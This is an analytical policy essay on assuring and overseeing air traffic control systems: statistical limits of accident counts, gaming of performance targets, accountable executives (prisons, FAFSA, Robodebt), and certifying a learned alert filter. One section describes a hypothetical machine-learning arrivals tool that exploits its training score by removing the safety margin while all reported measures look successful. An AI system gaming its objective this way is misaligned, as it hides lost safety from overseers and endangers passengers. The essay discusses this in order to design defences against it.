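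In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration races to overhaul America's air traffic control system by 2028*, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford says that not modernizing means losing efficiency, convenience, predictability and reliability, but not safety. It is reasonable to set a minimum level of safety and try to improve everything else, provided that someone would notice if safety fell below that level. Accidents are too rare for accident counts to show this in time.

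### Why accident counts cannot steer a safe system

If every flight has the same small probability *p* of an accident, independently of the others, the chance of *n* flights in a row without an accident is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, *n* must be large enough that an accident-free run would have at most a 5 percent chance if the rate were *p*. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* flights without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/*n*.

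If the target is one accident per 10 million flights, an operator needs 30 million flights without an accident to show that it has met the target. At 45,000 flights a day, roughly the volume of the US system, that takes about 1.8 years. A single facility with 800 flights a day would need more than 100 years. If one accident happens, the US system needs about 47 million flights instead, which takes almost three years.

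An increase in risk would take just as long to show up in accident counts. At the target rate, the national system would average about 1.6 accidents a year. If the risk doubled, it would average about 3.3, but it would still have one accident or none in roughly one year out of six. Even if the risk at the single facility rose tenfold, it would have no accidents in three years out of four.

The FAA's fatality rate for airlines jumped in the same way, from 0.4 to 6.7 deaths per 100 million people on board in successive years. If 750 million people are on board in a year, one crash that kills 50 of them adds 6.7 to the rate, so the jump does not show that flying became 17 times as dangerous.

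Both assumptions behind the formula are too optimistic. Flights are not independent, because they share weather, equipment and controllers. The router failure of November 2026 disrupted 17 regional control centres at once. Thousands of flights that depend on the same router are weaker evidence than the same number of independent flights, so the operator needs more than 30 million flights.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same while the flights accumulate. This is never quite true, and retraining makes it much less true. If a vendor retrains a nationwide learned system every three months, each version handles only about 4.1 million flights. Even if none of them has an accident, the upper bound on that version's accident rate is about 7 per 10 million flights, seven times the target. The operator could run the system for 20 years without an accident and never have enough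 flights on any one version to show that it met the target.

Some evidence from earlier versions should carry over, because a retrained filter that treats 99.9 percent of recorded alerts as before is not a new system. How much carries over depends on what is in the other 0.1 percent, and nobody can determine that from the accident record. With specified software, engineers can usually trace which functions a changed rule affects, although they can miss something, as they did when the NATS rewrite lost a safeguard.

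### Leading indicators

A leading indicator counts events or conditions that tend to come before accidents and are much more common. Examples are close encounters between aircraft, real alerts that a filter hid, and overdue equipment checks.

With the hypothetical alert filter, checking recordings would reveal a problem much sooner than counting accidents. Fifty towers like the one in the earlier example would have about 6,000 real alerts a year, and the filter would hide about 60 of them. If a retrained version hid twice as many, reviewers who checked every recording would find about 30 hidden alerts in a quarter instead of 15, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. If one hidden alert in 10,000 leads to a fatal collision, the collision rate would rise from one every 167 years to one every 83.

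An indicator is useful only if it tracks the danger that matters, so the count of hidden alerts needs to be broken down by type of traffic, as the tests are. Somebody also has to act on the number, as the close encounters near Washington before the January 2025 collision show.

An indicator becomes less reliable once a manager's career depends on it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines this problem in the English health service, where from 2001 the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance organization. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organizations did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

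Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming, all of which were common in the Soviet Union's planned economy. In a **ratchet effect**, managers avoid doing too well because the centre will base next year's target on this year's result. In a **threshold effect**, managers who are beating the target let their performance slip towards it. In **output distortion**, managers hit the target by neglecting something that nobody measures. For example, English family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, and a voter told Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign that this target stopped many patients from booking appointments further ahead.

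Ambulance crews had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood found that some services recorded many response times just under eight minutes and far fewer just above. Distances and traffic would not cause such a sharp drop at exactly eight minutes. Dispatchers may have contributed to it by giving priority to calls about to miss the target, but its sharpness suggests that staff were also adjusting the records.

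A service could also meet the target without falsifying a time. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further wait that the target did not measure. Ambulance staff also decided which calls counted as emergencies.

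Targets can still be useful. The London School of Economics (LSE), where Bevan was a professor, concludes from his research that targets with sanctions can work if they measure something important accurately and are hard to manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example and policing as a counterexample. This seems to overrate the ambulance figures, but it is partly right, because patients do need a fast response and an auditor can compare recorded times with telephone and vehicle logs.

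An operator that reports success is harder to oversee than one that reports failure. Bevan and Hood point out that if the centre does not know how honest its managers are, it cannot tell which of four situations it faces: all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, the numbers are accurate but the target's purpose has not been met, or somebody has manipulated the data. The last three problems could also occur with the ATO's indicators.

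| Indicator | How a manager could improve the number alone | A check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Close encounters | Rate borderline cases as less severe, or make life unpleasant for people who report them | Detect encounters automatically from radar tracks |
| Hidden real alerts | Review fewer recordings, or choose quiet hours | Have the overseer pick recordings at random, and report hidden alerts as a share of the real ones found |
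| Overdue equipment checks | Move the due dates, or do the quick checks first | Fix due dates in advance and publish the age of the oldest overdue check |

The number of voluntary reports should never be a performance target. If controllers report more mistakes this year, there may be more mistakes, or controllers may trust their managers more. A target to reduce the number of reports would penalize the openness that the AOV tries to encourage.

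### When a learned system trains on the operator's target

At a hypothetical airport, arriving aircraft must stay at least three miles apart. Controllers aim for about 3.6 miles because a pilot may be slow to reduce speed. A vendor builds a machine-learning tool that recommends speeds and turns. In training, the tool earns points for every minute of delay it saves and loses points whenever two simulated aircraft come closer than three miles.

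This score does not reward the extra 0.6 miles, so training is likely to produce a tool that spaces arriving aircraft, say, 3.1 miles apart. At the same approach speed, the airport can then land about 16 percent more aircraft an hour. Delays fall, and no two aircraft break the three-mile rule as long as every pilot responds promptly.

If the operator's targets are also punctuality and the number of times aircraft come too close, its managers will see a clear success. The vendor's test results will show the same success because they use the same measures. But almost all of the margin for a slow pilot or a gust of wind has gone, and neither the training score nor the performance agreement measures that margin. A similar loss could go unmeasured with a tool like SMART, whose reported benefits are savings in time and fuel.

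This is the threshold effect again, but without anyone cheating. Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity, and they sort managers by motive, from "saints" who report their own failures to "rational maniacs" who falsify data to hide what they do. Training can exploit a gap in the score without any motive, because it keeps whatever adjustments raise the score. A controller under pressure to save minutes knows what the extra distance is for and may refuse to give it up. When a tool has removed that distance, nobody feels guilty, and an investigator who interviews the staff may find that they all believed the tool was working well.

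### Limits, held-back measures and the overseer's part

Safety should be a limit on the other targets, not one item in a weighted score. If an agreement gave 50 points for punctuality, 20 for cost and 30 for safety, an executive who missed every safety target could still score 70 out of 100. A better rule would be: "The Administrator may give no credit for efficiency in a year in which the operator exceeded a safety limit."

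The same principle applies to the software. The operator could install a fixed rule, outside the learned part, that blocks any recommendation to space aircraft less than 3.5 miles apart. The tool would probably then space them 3.5 miles apart, but this would do little harm because the limit already includes a margin. The airport would gain about 3 percent in landings instead of 16. The other 13 percentage points came from using up the safety margin, and the operator should not have counted them as an improvement.

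Hard limits make it more tempting to manipulate the number, so the operator's managers should not be the only people who measure it. They also work badly for small counts. A tower that expects 1.2 hidden alerts a year would exceed a limit of two about one year in eight by chance. It would be fairer to apply the limit to many towers together, and to investigate a single tower's bad year before penalizing anyone.

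The overseer should also keep some measures out of the training and the executive's agreement. For the arrivals tool, these could include the average distance between aircraft, the number of abandoned landings, and how often controllers reject a recommendation. If punctuality improves while these get worse, the overseer has reason to look more closely. Bevan and Hood quote a description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they show where to investigate but do not give the answer.

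A held-back measure loses its value as the AOV uses it. After the AOV has objected twice to the distance between aircraft, the vendor will add distance to the training score, and the AOV will need another independent measure. It would also be unfair to cut executives' pay over a measure they had never heard of. A poor result on a held-back measure should therefore lead to an investigation, and only the investigation's findings should have consequences.

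The overseer needs a say in the targets. In the European scheme, national supervisory authorities draw up the performance plans, and the Commission checks them against the Union-wide targets. This keeps operators from setting their own targets, but it is slow. Six states, including France and Germany, submitted a joint plan in October 2024, and the European Commission (2026) was still issuing a decision on it in April 2026, more than a year into the period it covered.

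In the United States, the ATO's safety management system already requires it to coordinate its safety indicators and targets with the AOV. The annual performance agreement is a separate document, so its safety targets could differ from those coordinated with the AOV, and the executive could feel pressure to meet them instead. A short clause would connect the two: "The Administrator may not sign the agreement until the overseer has approved its safety limits and the method of measuring them." Last year's limits could stay in force until the overseer decides, so that the rest of the agreement isn't delayed.

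The overseer would also have to decide how quickly to tighten the limits. If it cut the runway risk limit from 0.38 to 0.08 after one good year, managers would learn to avoid good results, or at least to avoid recording them. If it left the limit at 0.38 forever, they could let performance get much worse without exceeding it. Bevan and Hood warn that efforts to reduce one of these effects tend to make the other worse. A workable compromise would be to fix the limit for several years and require the ATO to explain any rise in risk too large to be chance, even one within the limit.

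The AOV should not help set the targets for punctuality and cost. If it helped choose the on-time target, it would share some of the embarrassment when the ATO missed it, and would have a reason to be less strict with a tool that was expected to save a few minutes.

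## Naming the executive who answers for the system

The AOV can stay out of punctuality and cost targets only if someone else is clearly accountable for how the operator weighs those targets against safety. Aviation rules call this person the accountable executive, a named individual with final responsibility for safety and authority over the resources it requires. Any organization can name an executive, but giving that person the authority is harder.

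The executive who answers for the hypothetical alert filter needs control of budget and staff, because reviewers must be paid to look for the conflicts it hid. The reviewers' findings, especially the bad ones, have to reach the executive quickly, and the executive must be able to switch the filter off without first persuading the people who bought it. An executive who lacks any of these can end up blamed for failures they had no means to prevent. The executive must also stand to lose something by ignoring the findings, or they will have little reason to act on them.

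### Three versions of the role

The most demanding version applies to US airlines, charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, set out in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), requires the accountable executive to be the final authority over the company's operations, control the money and staff they need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive signs the safety policy, reviews safety performance and orders corrections. Other managers do most of the daily safety work but must report to the executive regularly. The company must also run a confidential reporting system, which gives staff another way to report problems to those above them.

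Part 5 does not cover air traffic control. If it did, the ATO's chief operating officer would struggle to meet its test. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Aviation Administration* section, the officer prepares a budget request and submits it to the FAA Administrator, who has final authority over appointing staff and acquiring equipment. The Administrator must delegate day-to-day operations to the officer and may delegate much more. But the FAA's organization directive lists choosing key personnel and broadly allocating resources among the Administrator's own decisions.

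The 2026 reorganization moved more of these functions away from the ATO. The FAA put finance, information technology and human resources into one office and modernization into another. The law still requires the Administrator to delegate oversight of modernization to the chief operating officer, so the chief operating officer and the head of the modernization office can now each claim or deny responsibility for a new system.

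Only the Administrator comes close to meeting Part 5's test for an accountable executive. But the Administrator is also the AOV's superior, so this choice would make one person responsible for both the operator's safety and the oversight of it. It would be better to give the chief operating officer more of the powers the test requires.

In Britain, every central government body, including each agency, has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for its use of public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires spending to have proper authority, meet high standards of conduct, offer value for money and be feasible. If a minister wants to go ahead with something that fails any of these standards, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. The officer must then carry out the direction, although it cannot make an unlawful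 act lawful. The officer also sends the papers to the auditor and to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and normally publishes the direction.

| | Accountable executive at a US airline | ATO chief operating officer | British agency chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Controls it | Requests it from the Administrator | Spends within limits the department delegates |
| Staff | Controls them | Manages them, but the Administrator has the final say on appointments | Manages them under central pay controls |
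| Power to stop an operation | Yes | Yes, but the Administrator can overrule | Yes, but the minister can overrule |
| Formal way to object to an order | None in Part 5 | None in the statute | Asks for a written direction |
| Consequences | Whatever the airline's board decides | Loss of the job or of a bonus of up to 30 percent of pay | Questioning by Parliament, and possible loss of the job |

The written direction is the feature most worth copying. It allows an official to object without resigning and the minister to openly overrule the objection. None of the four standards covers safety, so an operator of a dangerous system would need a fifth that does.

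The closest American equivalent is narrower. Each year the Administrator must send Congress a list, in order of urgency, of air traffic control investments that the President's budget leaves out. Congress would learn from this list that the ATO had wanted a new radar and not received it, but not that the chief operating officer had asked for ten people to review recordings and received two.

Officials without permanent appointments may find it harder to object at all, however capable they are, because they depend on the goodwill of the people they might have to refuse. According to the FAA, Franklin McIntosh served as acting chief operating officer from May 2025 before he got the job permanently. In mid-2026 the FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Leadership* page still listed an acting deputy and an acting head of safety. Britain partly addresses this problem by making a temporary accounting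 officer personally responsible to Parliament, and the absent officer does not need to ratify the temporary officer's decisions.

### Derek Lewis and the prison escapes

The prison service of England and Wales became an executive agency in 1993 under Derek Lewis, a businessman. Six high-risk prisoners escaped from Whitemoor prison in September 1994, and three more escaped from Parkhurst the following January. An inquiry by General Sir John Learmont found that Parkhurst had disregarded the most basic security measures, and it traced responsibility as high as the board that ran the service. Home Secretary Michael Howard published the report on 16 October 1995 and told the House of Commons the same day that Lewis had lost his post (Hansard, 1995).

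Howard defended himself in a debate three days later, also in Hansard (1995), saying that he was accountable to Parliament for everything in the prison service but responsible only for policy, while the director general was responsible for daily operations. Jack Straw had opened the debate for the opposition by arguing that the Prisons Act gave the Home Secretary all powers over prisons and made no such distinction. He added that one can judge a policy only by how it works in operation.

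Howard's distinction makes sense if the minister leaves operations alone. Learmont counted 1,000 documents sent to ministers in 83 working days, about 12 a day. Howard replied that he needed information to account to Parliament, and the count does not show who was giving orders.

The treatment of Parkhurst's governor is better evidence. Lewis had decided to move him to other duties. According to minutes that Straw read out, Howard asked whether the governor should be suspended instead, and said that a move would look like a fudge. Lewis kept to his decision. He claimed that Howard then announced, over Lewis's objection, that the governor would be removed that day. Howard insisted that every decision had been Lewis's, and pointed out that Lewis had told a committee that the change had to be immediate.

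Lewis sued, and The Independent reported that the Home Office paid him £220,000, in effect accepting that it had wrongfully dismissed him. The performance indicators had not settled who was at fault either. A letter in The Independent defending Lewis's record said the indicators had improved considerably, but conceded that the falling number of escapes did not reflect the significance of those from Whitemoor and Parkhurst.

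The filter could produce the same dispute. Deciding how many real alerts it may hide for a quieter screen is partly policy, while setting the threshold at a particular tower is operations. If an Administrator pressed for a quick national launch and the filter then hid a fatal conflict, the chief operating officer would be in Lewis's position. A written direction would have shown who made which decisions about the governor, though it would not have prevented the escapes.

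### The student aid form

The US student aid office, a performance-based organization like the ATO, had more of the right powers on paper, including some freedom over hiring and contracts. In December 2020 Congress ordered it to simplify the federal application for student aid, which millions of families fill in every year.

The form usually opened on 1 October. The new one opened on 30 December 2023, at first only for short periods, and colleges did not begin to receive applicants' records until March 2024. Some students whose parents had no Social Security number could not complete the form. GAO found that the office had not tested the system adequately, and that nearly three quarters of the 5.4 million calls to its call centre in the first five months went unanswered. By late August, the number of first-time applicants was about 9 percent lower than a year earlier.

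Richard Cordray, the chief operating officer, announced in April 2024 that he would leave. His departure does not show that accountability worked, because it came after the damage and did not establish which decisions had been his. Congress had set the legal deadline of 1 January and had not increased the office's budget to match its work. The administration had also given the office a large programme of student loan changes at the same time. A contractor had built the system that processed the forms.

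Cordray most clearly lacked the power to delay the launch. The law set a deadline, and the office launched two days before it. If a system isn't ready by a legal deadline, the executive can only launch a bad system or break the law by delaying.

For the following year's form, the Education Department brought in Jeremy Singer, the president of the College Board, to lead the work on this one system. The department tested the form with small groups of students from 1 October 2024 and opened it to everyone in November. This launch went much better than the previous year's. Singer's appointment may have helped, but he also had an existing form to start from and time to test it.

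### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple algorithm. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which he claims benefits. Averaging his income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that he failed to report A$13,000, and he must prove otherwise or repay benefits.

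Between 2015 and 2019 the government used this method to claim at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that lawyers at Social Services had advised in late 2014 that this kind of averaging was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 nevertheless said that the law did not need to change.

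Front-line staff saw the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for more than two years after her warning.

Australian law already made the head of each department answerable for its resources. But the scheme involved two departments, and each could treat its legality as partly the other's responsibility. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had already left the public service.

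Any clerk could have checked Robodebt's calculations with a calculator, although the case is sometimes cited as a warning about opaque algorithms. No responsible person could be found because of the organization, not the algorithm. A government should therefore name an executive for each dangerous system, as well as for each department, and require that person to see the legal advice before signing.

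### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns acts on rules its makers did not write and cannot fully predict, which also leaves its operator without enough control over it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

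The usual reply is that an executive can answer for the decision to deploy a system without predicting each output. A health minister who approves a vaccine knows roughly how many patients will have a severe reaction, but not which ones. Similarly, the chief operating officer can know that the filter hides about 1 percent of real alerts, or 60 a year across 50 towers, and can decide whether the benefit justifies that, without knowing which alert it will hide next.

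This reply works well for a filter that stays fixed between retrainings, because the operator can test the exact version it will use. It works less well for a system that keeps learning in service, the kind that most concerned Matthias, because the system may have changed since it was tested. An operator that wants somebody to answer for a dangerous system therefore has good reason to prohibit learning in service.

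The reply also depends on the quality of the test. If the filter hides 60 real alerts in a year, the executive accepted that risk and should be able to defend it. If it hides 200 and the executive leaves it on, the executive is clearly to blame. A failure that no reasonable test would have found is harder to judge. Matthias has a point here, since blaming the executive personally would be unfair, but the executive can still owe the public an explanation, a repair and compensation for the victims. Howard's distinction between accountability and responsibility is more useful here than it was for the prisons.

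### When front-line staff absorb the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes. But because of automation, they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at a very difficult moment. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the system that put them in that position.

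In air traffic control, the phrase "the human decides" can have the same effect. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds the FAA's planning tool SMART, says of the traffic managers who use it, "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge." He also says the tool draws on more than 200 data sources, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). A traffic manager can reject a recommendation that looks wrong but can't recheck 200 sources during a busy shift, so the manager's responsibility for a plausible but mistaken recommendation must be small.

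Even a sensible safety measure can shift blame from the operator to an individual controller. Under one proposal, the filter would dim some alerts instead of removing them. If a controller then overlooks a dimmed alert, the log will record that the system displayed it. An investigator could conclude that the controller ignored a warning, even though the operator had installed software to make that warning less noticeable.

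The operator can guard against this by adopting a rule before any accident: "A controller answers for a decision only if the controller had the information, the time and the authority to decide differently." Controllers would still answer for carelessness, such as leaving a position unattended. The rule matters most just after an accident, when managers are under pressure to act against someone close to it. After the 2025 collision, the FAA reassigned managers at the Washington tower.

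### How responsibility disappears between three offices

Suppose the filter moves to a tower with heavy helicopter traffic and hides a real conflict. Three people could each honestly argue that the fault lies elsewhere.

The chief AI officer, a post that US federal agencies have had to fill since 2024, checked that the project had a test plan and the right documents. The vendor met its contract, which required the filter to hide no more than 1 percent of real alerts overall and did not mention helicopters. The operations chief relied on the AI officer's clearance and the vendor's results. Nobody was assigned to check whether the test recordings resembled the traffic at this tower.

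Such a question could get lost among even more offices at the FAA. The modernization office plans new systems, the new safety management office sets common methods, and the ATO operates the result. A chief technology officer for air traffic control is legally responsible for the proper operation of its technology. The Administrator appoints this officer, who reports to the chief operating officer. According to the FAA, its acting chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, has managed both the ATO's programme managers and its safety and training staff, so a warning about a new system could pass through the person responsible for delivering it.

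The operations chief should sign for the system, because that person can reduce traffic or add a controller when the software performs badly. A chief AI officer understands the software better but can do neither. A vendor can pay damages, but it does not know the tower or answer to the legislature. The operations chief may know little about machine learning, and so needs technical staff who do not report to the project's managers.

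The AI officer and the vendor should give the signer written statements of what they tested and what they did not. The signer considers these statements but still makes the decision. HM Treasury applies the same principle to spending. An accounting officer may ask another body for written assurance about its analysis, but the final judgement remains the officer's.

### What the sign-off should contain

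A signature under "I approve the alert filter" would be nearly useless after an accident, because nobody could tell which filter the executive had approved, for what, or for how long. A usable sign-off fits on one or two pages. For the hypothetical filter at 50 towers, it could look like this:

| Entry | What the executive signs |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2 at its tested threshold. Any retrained version or new threshold needs a new signature |
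| Permitted uses | Conflicts between airborne aircraft at the 50 listed towers. Not for runway alerts |
| Known limits | Hides about 1 in 100 real alerts. The tests included few helicopters at night, so the filter may not hide alerts involving them |
| Stopping conditions | 25 or more hidden real alerts across the 50 towers in a quarter, or any hidden alert with a projected distance under 500 feet. A tower supervisor may also switch the filter off at any time |
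| Expiry date | 12 months after signature. The filter then goes off and the original conflict alert remains |

The stopping condition needs a limit that is rarely reached by chance but usually catches a real increase. At the expected rate of 15 hidden alerts a quarter, the count would reach 25 by chance about once in 90 quarters. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 25 in roughly five quarters out of six. A limit of 30 would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would miss a doubling in nearly half of all quarters.

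If the vendor retrains the filter every three months, the executive has to sign off four times a year. That is a nuisance, but a version that passes the tests the overseer has already approved would need only a one-page addendum. A new chief operating officer should also have to renew every sign-off within 60 days, or the systems are switched off. Without this rule, an official could inherit a dozen learned systems and never have examined one.

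The document should also say what happens if the executive refuses to sign. A clause modelled on the British direction would read: "If the Administrator orders the system into use without the executive's signature, the order must be in writing, and the Administrator must send it to the overseer and to Congress within five days." The overseer would keep its power to block the system, so this order could override only the executive's objection.

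Even with expiry dates, busy executives may renew everything by habit. Refusing a renewal would also get harder every year, because switching off a tool that controllers have come to rely on can be dangerous. The operator should therefore begin each renewal three months early, put the past year's count of hidden alerts above the signature line, and schedule the controllers' practice without the filter before the expiry date.

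## Approving a learned system before it enters service

Somebody has to show that the alert filter works before an executive can responsibly sign for it. Aviation has an established way of showing that ordinary software works, and it starts from written requirements.

### Tracing a requirement to the code

The main industry standards are DO-178C for software on aircraft and DO-278A for ground systems. Under both, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. For the ordinary conflict alert that runs underneath the filter, the top requirement might be to give controllers 30 seconds' warning whenever two aircraft are going to pass within 500 feet of each other. Engineers derive from this a requirement to project both tracks forward at every radar update, and then a more detailed one that gives the formula for the closest distance. Testers check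 the code with one pair of tracks that will pass at 490 feet and another at 510.

Reviewers follow these links in both directions to find requirements with no code, which the developers forgot to implement, and code with no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for. Developers of the more critical software also measure which code the tests ran, because an untested branch means that a test is missing or the branch should not be there.

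Tracing can fail, as it did with the duplicate waypoints in NATS's flight plan software. But investigators could find the missing logic afterwards, and programmers could add it.

### Where the chain breaks

According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024), designers cannot trace requirements from one level to the next when software is trained. They cannot derive detailed requirements that describe a neural network, or show that those requirements together satisfy the one above them. The network consists of thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can trace any individual weight to a higher requirement.

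The filter's top requirement is easy to write, for example that it must hide fewer than 1 in 1,000 real alerts. But individual weights can't be checked against that requirement, because a weight of 0.37 is neither right nor wrong by itself. Measuring which code the tests ran doesn't help either. A network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so a single alert can run nearly every line without showing how the filter handles other alerts.

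The training data serve as part of the specification. Developers give the filter labelled examples instead of defining a real conflict. Leaving a kind of traffic out of the examples has a similar effect to leaving it out of a specification, but nobody can find the gap by reading the code. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which covers new technology in the airspace system, acknowledges that existing software assurance has no requirements for this kind of learning.

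A passed test is also weaker evidence for a learned system than for conventional software. A tester who has checked a conventional conflict alert at 490 feet can read the code and conclude that it will also sound at 300 feet, because the same comparison covers both distances. A network may work correctly at both distances and still fail at 400 feet when one aircraft is turning. Its test results apply only to situations like those tested, and it is hard to know beforehand which differences will affect the network's output.

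Unusual inputs do occur in service. Homendy told Congress that the Army helicopter in the Washington collision had a broken solder connection, which made its transponder send the wrong aircraft address. The fault played no part in the accident, but a filter that used the address to look up the aircraft type would have received an input its developers might never have thought to test.

### How good the filter has to be

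The case for a filter rests largely on *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), which examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 FAA facilities and estimated that 81 to 87 percent were nuisance alerts. These alerts were correct by the system's rules but gave controllers no useful information. The NTSB cited this estimate after the Washington collision. In the half hour before that accident, the conflict alert was audible in the background of 18 of the tower's radio transmissions.

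The estimate appears to combine alerts that controllers did not respond to with alerts about conflicts they had already acted on. In towers and approach control, controllers did not respond to 44 percent of alerts, and they had acted before the alert in 67 percent of the cases where they did respond. Together, these groups make up about 81 percent of all alerts. The same calculation gives 87 percent for en route centres, where 62 percent of alerts got no response. Many "nuisance" alerts therefore concerned real conflicts that a controller had already dealt with. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the lower figures of 44 and 62 percent for unnecessary conflict alerts.

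It is less clear that nuisance alerts make controllers miss real ones. Allendoerfer and his colleagues thought they might, and the NTSB repeated the concern. But *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, a study of 497 alerts of which 47 percent were false, found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones. Those data came from en route control, and tower controllers, who also look out of the window, may behave differently.

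Nobody knows how much more attentive controllers will become, so the AOV has good reason to ask that the filter hide no more than 1 real alert in 1,000, even though the sign-off sketched for the 50 towers allowed 1 in 100. A filter that hides 1 in 100 helps the hypothetical tower only if the share that controllers overlook falls from 5 percent to less than about 4. If it hides 1 in 1,000, the share only has to fall below 4.9 percent.

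The ATO should also try a simpler remedy first. The present system uses three algorithms to detect conflicts but displays the same alert whichever one triggered it. The NTSB recommended making alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, and an FAA manager told its hearing that colours or different sounds were available. Engineers could approve such a change by ordinary tracing. The filter would then have to outperform the improved alert, not just today's.

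### Setting the boundary and checking the data

The evidence covers only certain conditions, so developers begin by writing these down as an operating domain. For example, Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin, a simulated copy of British airspace, for training and testing AI controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) limits the real airspace the twin represents to the en route airspace of NATS's London Area Control Centre, between about 19,500 and 66,000 feet, so the developers can mostly ignore helicopters and drones. Anyone who wanted to use a Bluebird agent near an airport would know from this definition that the tests did not cover that airspace.

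For the filter, the domain might look like this:

| Condition | The filter may hide an alert | The alert always goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The 50 listed towers | Any other tower, or a new helicopter route until someone has tested it |
| Aircraft | Two aeroplanes, or an aeroplane and a helicopter by day | Helicopters at night, drones and unknown types |
| Radar data | Both tracks updated in the last five seconds | A track that is missing or jumps |

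Ordinary code outside the filter can check each of these conditions as an alert arrives. The harder problem is that a domain can include many more combinations of conditions than the data covers. Fifty towers, day and night, four pairings of aircraft and three kinds of weather make 1,200 combinations. A test with 3,000 real alerts would average 2.5 per combination, and many combinations would have none.

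The next step is to check the data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA 2026) suggests asking how developers selected, labelled and protected their data, and whether the data are representative. For the filter, this means comparing the traffic mix in the recordings with the mix at the towers, and having a second team label a sample without seeing the first team's labels.

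Developers also need to keep near copies of training alerts out of the test data. One conflict can set off several alerts within a minute. If developers divide the recordings at random, these alerts will end up in both the training and test data, and the filter's score will be too high. Developers can avoid this by testing on recordings from later months, or from towers that contributed nothing to training. The second method also gives some idea of how well the filter would work at a new tower.

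### Three thousand real conflicts

The 3/*n* rule for accident-free flights also applies to hidden alerts. To be 95 percent confident that the filter hides fewer than 1 in 1,000 real alerts, the AOV needs about 3,000 independent real conflicts with none hidden.

Fifty towers would produce 3,000 real conflicts in six months, while one tower would need 25 years. The ATO can collect these conflicts without any risk by running the filter in shadow mode, in which it scores live alerts while controllers still see all of them. Reviewing the alerts would take the most work. At the hypothetical rate of one real alert in 100, reviewers would have to find the 3,000 real ones among 300,000. At two minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years' work for one person. Software could use radar tracks to sort the obvious cases, but the result would then depend on that software too.

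Even 3,000 conflicts say little about rare kinds of traffic:

| Real alerts in the test | Number, with none hidden | Highest share the filter could be hiding, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Involving a helicopter | 300 | 1 percent |
| Involving a helicopter at night | 30 | 9.5 percent |
| On a new helicopter route | 0 | No limit |

The examples must also be independent. If the same helicopter makes the same turn every morning, 200 alerts about it are closer to one example than to 200. A test that passes good filters more often also needs more conflicts. If the AOV allowed two hidden alerts instead of none, a filter at half the limit would pass 39 percent of the time instead of 22, but the test would need about 6,300 conflicts.

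Testers can fill some gaps by altering recordings or simulating rare conflicts. This is a good way to find faults, but it cannot show how often the filter will fail in service, because nobody knows how often the invented situations occur.

### What an examiner can see

Project Bluebird tested its AI agents with the exams that NATS gives its trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes about 30 practice exercises that developers could run as often as they liked, and separate exam exercises that the project held back. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exams. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor made the final judgment.

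Both agents failed in January 2025 and were unsatisfactory on safety. Developers revised one of them, Hawk, and by August it was satisfactory at controlling, planning and coordination but still unsatisfactory on safety. If the second round reused the same three exercises, the detailed feedback from the first would have made the second round easier.

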